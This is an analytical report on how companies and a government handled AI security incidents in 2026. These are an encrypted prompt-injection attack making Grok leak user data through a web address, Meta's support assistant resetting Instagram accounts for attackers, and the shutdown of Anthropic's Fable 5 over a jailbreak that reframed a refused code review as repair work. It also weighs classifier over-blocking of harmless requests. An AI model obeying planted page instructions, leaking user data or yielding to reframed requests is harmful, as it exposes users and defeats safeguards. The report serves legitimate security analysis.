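Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 3 June 2026 the security firm Adversa AI told xAI that a web page could steal data from a Grok user who only asked for a summary of it. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) explains that the page contains encrypted instructions and what is needed to decrypt them. Grok's filters don't decrypt the text they check, so they miss the instructions. Grok then decrypts the instructions with its code-running tool, treats the result as trustworthy, and opens a web address containing the user's name, rough location, subscription level and side of the conversation.

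xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the first report, and Adversa published the next day without the details needed to repeat it. Adversa sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it gains from the publicity, but Ars Technica also reported that Grok was still leaking when its story went up. No public confirmation of a fix appears to have followed.

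*Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, from the security company Gridinsoft, stresses that this was a controlled demonstration, not a confirmed breach, and that the attack works only when Grok is browsing the web for the user. The attack also exposes less data than a whole mailbox, though that data can still be very private, like the conversation about the user's health in Adversa's demonstration. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, but xAI has made no comparable statement about Grok, so the absence of known victims is weaker evidence that no users were affected.

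xAI had dismissed a similar warning before. In 2024 the researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red reported that a malicious image could make Grok leak a user's messages. xAI closed the report, claiming that the flaw had no practical impact. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* counters that the leak worked at the first try on three volunteers.

The company was able to act quickly on a different problem. In July 2026, while Adversa's report was waiting, another researcher revealed that the coding tool Grok Build was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed, because of a design fault rather than an injection. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which uses the company's newer name, reports that the uploads appeared to stop shortly after the researcher's findings were published, without users installing anything.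 The company also promised to delete what it had collected. Stopping an upload is probably easier than repairing a browsing agent, but the upload problem was also public, while the one Adversa had reported was not.

Suspending all of Grok in June would have stopped the leak, but it would also have cut off everyone who used Grok for anything else. The attack depended on Grok opening an address supplied by a page it was reading. xAI could have switched off that ability, or made Grok ask the user before contacting a new site, which is close to what Adversa recommends. Either measure would have left ordinary chat untouched. If neither was feasible, xAI could have withdrawn web browsing until it had a fix. The case for withdrawing it became stronger on 20 August, when potential attackers learned that the method existed and that Grok was still vulnerable to it.

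## Meta's support assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts, 2026

The flaws in the coding and office assistants have no known victims. But in the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through an AI support tool run by Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta switched the tool off, which was sensible because no other company's chatbot can reset an Instagram password. However, the shutdown came more than six weeks after the attacks began and may have been incomplete at first.

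### How the assistant came to reset passwords

Meta began testing its support assistant on Facebook in December 2025. *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (Meta, 2025) already listed account recovery as one of the assistant's intended uses. In March 2026 the company released the assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve problems, including password resets, "from start to finish" and usually respond in under five seconds. The assistant also began helping people who couldn't log in, starting with "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

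Instagram's users needed better support. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

Account recovery is hard to automate safely because the person asking for help can't log in to prove who they are. Services usually send a link or code to the email address already on the account, since a thief presumably can't read that inbox. Someone who has lost access to that address needs to offer other proof, such as the selfie video Meta added as an option in 2025. A system that accepts a new address without any other proof will give the account to anyone who asks for it.

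Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, posted on Telegram, in which an attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the owner of an Instagram account. The attacker then asked Meta's support assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address, and with the code the attacker could set a new password.

The attacks began on 17 April, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Hackers may have known of the flaw for longer. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months.

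Instructions for the attack spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May. That weekend, pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

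Other attackers wanted money. Collectors pay thousands of dollars for very short usernames, and the hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

In its March announcement, Meta had also described AI systems that could prevent takeovers by detecting when someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile, even if each step looked harmless on its own. The VPN may have helped attackers avoid this detection by making them appear to log in from the owner's area.

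### Counting the victims

Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reported 37 users in that state and explained how Meta counted those affected. Meta included an account if someone had reset its password through the tool, its owner had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), and an outsider had probably got in.

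Meta calls the Nebraska figure an "upper bound" because some owners may have reset their passwords and logged in themselves. *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot* (Roth, 2026) reports that the Maine letter has the same caveat. Some coverage reported the maximum as a minimum. For example, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gives the total as "at least" 20,225. In July, The Next Web (2026) put the number at 34,000, which does not match Meta's filing.

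However, the figure is an upper bound only on takeovers, not on the number of people affected. Meta did not count people whose passwords an attacker reset if two-factor authentication then blocked the login.

This may explain some of the disagreement over whether two-factor authentication worked. The CyberSec Guru reported in a headline that hackers had bypassed it, but the hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, reported an unexplained password change on one account, which could have happened even if the attacker never got in. She also reported that a second account was hacked despite having two-factor authentication, which is harder to reconcile with Meta's explanation unless the attacker changed only the password there too.

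### What Meta switched off, and when the attacks stopped

Meta told Nebraska that on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the recovery tool, removed the faulty code path, and invalidated every outstanding reset link from that path. If the links had stayed valid, an attacker with an unused one could still have taken over an account after the shutdown. Meta also required the owners of potentially affected accounts to pass a security check before logging in again. Instagram itself stayed online, so most users lost only the recovery tool.

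On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"* (Koebler, 2026) reported that people in hacking channels were also saying the method no longer worked. But The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that more users lost access to their accounts on Tuesday, and that members of Telegram channels where the method had circulated claimed it still worked.

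Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a possible explanation from users of one Telegram channel, who claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the app. Such a button only sends a request to the company's servers, so if the servers still accept that request, anyone who can write a short script can send it without the button.

A shutdown of that kind would have disrupted legitimate users about as much as a complete shutdown, but it would have prevented much less harm. Locked-out users would have lost the service because they rely on the button, while skilled attackers could have continued.

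Nobody has publicly confirmed the claim about the button, and some of Tuesday's reports could have other causes. Some owners may not have noticed weekend thefts until then. Meta was also sending password-reset notices and asking some people security questions at login, which people who weren't expecting them could easily have mistaken for an attack. But Wong reported that both incidents described above happened after Meta had announced the fix.

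Meta's letter is better evidence than Stone's statement, because it is a formal notice to a state attorney general and specifies what the company removed. But Meta wrote it on 5 June, so its engineers could have missed a route on 31 May and closed it a day or two later without the letter mentioning it. The method most likely stopped working for most attackers on 31 May or 1 June, and for any who remained soon after 2 June, the date of the last known reports.

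It is also unclear whether the recovery tool came back. Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool, but does not seem to have announced a relaunch. In late November, Meta's product page for the assistant listed password resets and help for logged-out users, but the wording was the same before the attacks, so Meta may not have updated the page.

Meta did continue to use AI for support in general. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* reported in October that a user whose accounts Meta had disabled could find only chatbots to talk to. She was appealing a ban, so her case does not show whether the assistant could again reset passwords for locked-out users.

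### Jailbreak, prompt injection or missing identity check

The CyberSec Guru called the attack prompt injection. The label partly fits because the assistant treated a stranger's words as if they had the account owner's authority, and the victim was an innocent third party, as in an indirect injection. But the attacker typed the request directly into a chat meant for support requests, rather than hiding instructions in an email or a web page. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for letting a chatbot skip through the whole recovery process.

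The attack could be called a jailbreak because the attacker was the user, lied about owning the account, and got the assistant to do something it should have refused. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. However, a jailbreak has to get past a safeguard, and it is unclear which one these attackers got past. The request in the video was plain and polite, with no role-play or cipher. If Meta had never told the assistant to refuse unfamiliar addresses, the assistant broke no rule by complying.

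Meta blamed a missing identity check. Because of a bug, separate code failed to compare the address the user gave with the one on the account. Meta wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". If so, attackers could have taken over accounts just as easily through an ordinary web form connected to the same code.

This explanation suits Meta because it blames a bug rather than the decision to let a chatbot handle account recovery. It also differs slightly from what the video seemed to show. Meta describes a reset link going to the wrong address, but MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the assistant changed the email address on the account itself. If MacRumors is right, Meta had given the assistant a more dangerous power than the company's letter suggests. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have asked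 for proof of identity. Many agents would have, but human staff can be exploited too, and thieves have long stolen usernames by bribing telecom employees to transfer a victim's phone number.

The missing check still seems the best explanation, because the attack apparently needed no clever wording. Meta can fix this flaw completely with ordinary code that compares two email addresses, since the result is the same however persuasive the request is. Retraining the model to resist persuasion would probably have left other phrasings that worked. Microsoft had no such complete fix for the underlying weakness behind EchoLeak. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine treats the Meta case as a problem of "AI agent authorization", meaning the rules on what an agent may do and for whom.

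### Why attackers had no substitute

Only Meta's systems can issue a working reset link for an Instagram account. A rival chatbot could write a reset request for the attacker but could not grant it. The attackers exploited the authority Meta had given its support assistant, and switching the assistant off removes that authority. For this method, U (the share of the harm that cannot move to a substitute) was therefore close to 1.

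The thieves could also trick owners into revealing their passwords, break into their email or hijack their phone numbers, as they had done for years. These methods take more skill or money, so they are worth using for a username that sells for thousands of dollars but not for most of the accounts on Meta's list. A shutdown therefore protects ordinary users almost completely, but owners of valuable usernames only partly.

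Meta's upper bound works out to about 450 hijacked accounts a day between 17 April and 31 May. At that rate, attackers would have hijacked roughly 4,500 more if the tool had stayed on for another ten days. If a tenth of those thefts would have happened anyway by older methods, switching it off prevented about 4,050 thefts. The tenth is a guess, but the daily rate is probably too low for June, because the instructions had just spread on Telegram.

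The shutdown hurt people who were locked out of their accounts, including some victims of the same attack, because it left them one fewer way back in. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that people whose accounts had been stolen could not reach a human for help. A staffed help desk would have made the tool easier to switch off. When DPD disabled its chatbot, for example, customers could still phone the company. Even without a help desk, a delay in recovering an account is usually less serious than having a stranger take it over and read its private messages.

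Meta could instead have kept the tool running and sent reset links only to addresses already on file. This would still have helped people who had forgotten their passwords, though not those who had also lost access to their email. But the code that should have enforced this rule had failed, so turning off the tool was safer until engineers had repaired and tested the code. After that, the restricted version would have been better than no tool.

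Meta would probably have prevented more harm by noticing the attacks sooner. At the average rate, shutting down a week earlier would have spared about 3,100 accounts. The real number could be higher if thefts increased towards the end of May, or lower if most came early. The shutdown could not undo earlier thefts. Meta could return an account to its owner, but the attacker would still know what was in any messages they had read.

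## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users three days after launching them. In the Microsoft, DPD and Meta cases, the companies decided for themselves what to switch off. The public got Fable 5 back after 19 days. Anthropic and the government agree on most of the dates, but not on how serious the jailbreak was or whether Anthropic refused to deal with it. Some critics doubt that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order.

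### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained on 30 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety classifiers blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

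Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have access to much the same abilities without being vetted. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore be more dangerous than one of an ordinary chatbot, but only if it unlocked those abilities.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on this problem. The company, the US government, UK AISI and outside firms also spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and by Anthropic's account none of them found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Since the US government took part in the testing, neither it nor Anthropic is likely to have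 thought Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak.

### The bypass was a user's direct request

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of the launch and wrote a report on a way around its safeguards. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who said Anthropic was not paying her. According to what she told The Atlantic, reproduced in Willison (2026), the testers gave Fable deliberately insecure code. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they described the job as ordinary repair work. They then carried out some further steps by hand.

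This was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection because the request came from the testers, not from instructions hidden in the code.

Moussouris described the result as "the model working as intended", which seems slightly too generous. Fable had refused the first version of the request, so the safeguards did cover the task, and Anthropic later classed the bypass as a minor jailbreak. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June, but its 12 June statement had described only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reported that weaker models could produce the same demonstration.

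### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, drawing on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

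In another account, a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to an administration request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). If so, officials may have had doubts about Fable 5 before Jassy spoke to them.

At least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), though it is unclear what they reported. CNAS refers to reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

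On Friday 12 June, Bessent met national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials to discuss the model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw it. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details.

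Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, but the 90-minute deadline left Anthropic barely any choice. Anthropic later trained a classifier to block the technique, during about two weeks of work with the government. On the Friday afternoon, it could probably have done little except withdraw the models or block a much wider range of coding requests.

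Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues instead argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things, but they did not persuade officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any foreign person "wherever located". This included foreigners living in the United States, because US rules can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. The order therefore applied to a Brazilian student in Boston and to Anthropic's foreign engineers, but Lutnick did not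 tell Anthropic to close either model to Americans.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, because an email address or a payment card doesn't prove citizenship. The order took effect immediately, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to exclude all foreigners was to suspend access for everyone. Officials probably expected this, since they had spent the day trying to get the models withdrawn. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the shutdown was not believed to affect the preview version of Mythos in use at the National Security Agency (NSA).

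The formal reason for the order was the risk of foreign military use, not the jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without giving supporting facts.

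The stated danger helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would give nothing new to the Glasswing partners, who already had the less restricted model. But the government was separately worried about who those partners were. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for an earlier version of Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

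A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. But the Post reported that the episode damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the administration's "AI czar", gave the fullest public explanation of the government's reasons in a post on X the day after the order. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined,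 and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks wanted them lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

Sacks presented all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is an adviser's account rather than an official finding. Other officials gave their reasons anonymously. One complained to Axios that Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork" (*They screwed us*, 2026). Another blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

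The table compares the main claims from Anthropic's statement of 12 June, Sacks's post, CNAS and the two Axios reports.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | The administration and its advisers |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | The government knew about it in advance and approved it | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway |
| The first demand | A call at 1 p.m. on 12 June | Hours of talks from early that day |
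| Anthropic's response | It did not refuse to resolve the issue | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model |
| The evidence | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak | A "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak |
| The danger | The flaws were minor and other public models could find them | A bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is bound to be serious |

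Some of these claims are compatible. Anthropic may have had only verbal evidence from the government, but it knew about the technique. Amazon had already notified the company, and Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Anthropic lacked the government's own explanation of why the finding threatened national security.

The word "refused" is also open to interpretation. CNAS writes more neutrally that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. That seems certain, since the models were still running when Lutnick's letter arrived. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that this was "not a real issue". People at Anthropic who believed the bypass was harmless could easily have argued this in a way that officials heard as a refusal.

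A source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This may be right, and a voluntary pause of Fable 5 would probably have been better for Anthropic, which could then have kept Mythos 5 running for its partners. But the company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release new ones. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

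The dispute over the launch is harder to settle. Axios first reported that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". Two days later, it reported that Anthropic said it had "explicit approval", which is a stronger claim. Officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, presumably the one of 2 June. However, agencies had until August to set up that order's formal process for assessing models, so Anthropic could not have completed it before launching Fable 5.

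### The terms on which the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a way to judge how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

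Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the order and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked when officials had first contacted Anthropic, whether officials had given the company a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had tested other companies' models to the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June.

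That day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, on terms described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

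The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, to a set of US organisations. This makes sense as a form of verified access, because the government could check a list of organisations more easily than it could assess how well a classifier would work once the whole public could use the model.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The law firm Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic in his letter:

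- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the company agreed to these in exchange. Anthropic went further in its own announcement, offering officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and safeguards before a broad release. It also promised computing power for government research and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. By then, the company had made the fix Sacks wanted, having trained a new classifier against the technique Amazon found.

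Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality, although the original order concerned only foreigners. Export law seems to have been mainly the quickest available way to take the model offline. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on X of two weeks' work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a broader aim than keeping it from foreign militaries. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that Lutnick decided the new safeguards dealt with the risk from foreign military intelligence.

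### Whether the order was retaliation

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the administration for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". That label, which no US business had received before, barred military contractors from using the models in Pentagon work.

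Anthropic sued. Calvert (2026) explains in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that the company's claim depends on the government having punished it for publicly stating its views and sticking to them. In March, a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction. The digital-rights group EFF (2026), which supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the court as calling the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction is not a final judgment, but it shows that a judge had already found the government's security argument unconvincing in a dispute with Anthropic.

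In June EFF argued that the export controls took the administration's "war on Anthropic even further", though it wrongly described them as an executive order. They came in a letter from Lutnick. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) also finds "bad blood", because many of the same people were involved in both disputes.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did little to dispel that impression when he posted, soon after the shutdown, that every passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Popov reported the post in *Шеф Пентагона назвал правильным изгнание Anthropic из военного министерства* for the Russian outlet Vesti. The post is good evidence that Hegseth was still hostile to Anthropic, but not that he had any part in Lutnick's decision.

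The anonymous briefings are more revealing because they came from people closer to the decision. Much of what officials told Axios was about Anthropic's manner. They said the company did not know how to speak to the administration, and they resented its choice of an outside expert they considered a "radical Democrat". One source suggested that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough. It is hard to see how a better attitude would make a dangerous model safe, though a regulator does need to trust a company that asks it to accept an imperfect safeguard.

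The government also targeted only Anthropic, which looks arbitrary if the Amazon technique gave users nothing they couldn't get from rival models. An official responded that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That distinction is reasonable only if the technique could unlock abilities that Mythos had and weaker models lacked.

Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Their denials are weak evidence by themselves, because officials would deny a vindictive motive whether or not they had one. The events before the shutdown are better evidence against a connection. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious interest in helping the government hurt it. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had also been improving since the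 spring. The administration had approved the list of 111 organisations and let the June launch go ahead, although a government looking for revenge could have objected before the models came out.

Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University Law School told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon lawsuits and the export order involve different legal authorities. She thought the order could still supply arguments in those lawsuits, possibly for either side. For example, Anthropic could present it as part of a pattern of punishment, while the government could cite the jailbreak as a reason for caution about the company.

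The terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls are also evidence against revenge as the main motive. The three commitments concern security and do not cover autonomous weapons or surveillance, the issues in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic also got its models back in under three weeks. It seems more likely that officials had a real security concern but, after months of quarrels, little patience with Anthropic's explanations. They might have given a company they trusted a weekend to examine Amazon's report instead of 90 minutes.

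## What the Fable 5 shutdown achieved and what it cost

The order of 12 June could prevent harm only if a jailbroken Fable 5 gave attackers something they couldn't get from another model. The technique in Amazon's report probably gave them nothing new. A better argument for the order is that a bypass found in the first week might be an early sign of worse ones. But the shutdown took the model away from people who used it to defend computer systems. The repair that ended the shutdown also made Fable 5 somewhat worse at ordinary coding.

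### What weaker models could already do

During the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It reported on 30 June that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. The company named eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

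If that is right, the technique gave its users almost no added capability. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June could have got the same results that night from GPT-5.5, or from Kimi, which no US order to Anthropic could take offline.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted access to its model restored. The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, the security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers put the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and she mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. It seems that people with ordinary access to Opus didn't need a bypass. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she doesn't say how well each model did.

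Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This finding is relevant to how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak in general, but it does not show whether other models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.

By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws for the comparison. Even if every result is correct, weaker models might match Fable 5 on that code and still fall well behind it on code whose flaws nobody has found yet. Finding new flaws is much of what makes Mythos 5 dangerous. If the request to "fix this code" also got Fable 5 to search a bank's software for unknown weaknesses, an attacker would gain from using it instead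 of a weaker model.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws described in Amazon's report. The comparison is therefore decent but incomplete evidence of safety, and it makes the finding weak evidence of danger.

### Whether a small bypass was a warning

Officials had some reason to worry about what might come next. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Amazon's researchers got past them on one task within days. UK AISI's earlier jailbreak, which CNAS described, also worked on longer agent tasks. According to a short note by the risk consultancy RANE, Amazon's report also made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

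The agent tasks matter because hacking takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, argues that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for each exchange has to do extra work each time and gets worse results. This is a good reason to take a jailbreak seriously if it keeps working through a long task, and not to panic over a narrow one.

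A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large the risk had to be to justify the shutdown. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million users each lost 5 cents a day by using something else, the shutdown cost them $190 million over 19 days. If there was a 1% chance that criminals would find and use a serious jailbreak in that time, the jailbreak would have had to do $19 billion of damage for the shutdown to break even. At a 10% chance, the figure falls to $1.9 billion. This second figure isn't absurd, since OpenAI plans for scenarios that include a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into the international banking system.

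The risk returned on 1 July, which weakens this defence of the order. A jailbreak that nobody had found by 12 June could still be found in July, unless Anthropic had used the time to make that harder. The new classifier targeted Amazon's technique. It may have helped a little against others, because a more cautious classifier blocks more requests of every kind, but the shutdown mostly postponed the danger by 19 days.

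Nobody had reported a worse jailbreak by the time the model returned, either. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's testers later found no cheap one. Officials couldn't have known this on 12 June, so a precaution could still have been reasonable. But a pause of a few days to check for worse jailbreaks would have been easier to justify than a suspension that lasted until Anthropic had fixed a minor jailbreak.

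### A stricter classifier and more false alarms

Anthropic's classifiers place requests about computer security on a range from harmless to dangerous. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

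Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after the launch, asking "What is protein?" got a user moved to a weaker model.

Anthropic says the request in Amazon's report fell within this margin and the model answered it. The company trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies to that specific technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a different wording or trick.

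When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, so an attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment today may get much the same result from Opus 4.8. The fix protects people only if Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8 on harder code, which the published comparison leaves open. Anthropic can't easily argue both that the technique was harmless and that blocking it made the world safer, and to its credit it presents the fix mainly as caution.

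Moussouris thinks no repair could have worked without hurting defenders. Programmers who patch a security flaw have to test the patch, she argues, and a proper test tries the attack that the patch should stop. An attacker can use the same few lines of code to demonstrate the attack, so a classifier that blocks the code for attackers will also block it for defenders.

Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and promises to refine it. Moussouris (2026) replies in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this is the daily work of defence. She is right that defenders bear much of the burden, but neither she nor Anthropic gives a false-alarm rate, so it's hard to say how large that burden is.

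Even a good classifier can produce many false alarms, because attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million debugging requests come from attackers, and that the classifier blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It stops 99 bad requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 harmless requests for each bad one. Most users whose harmless requests are blocked still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so they lose some quality rather than the whole service. But that loss continues for as long as the classifier stays that strict, whereas the shutdown ended after 19 days.

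### Whether the repair needed a shutdown

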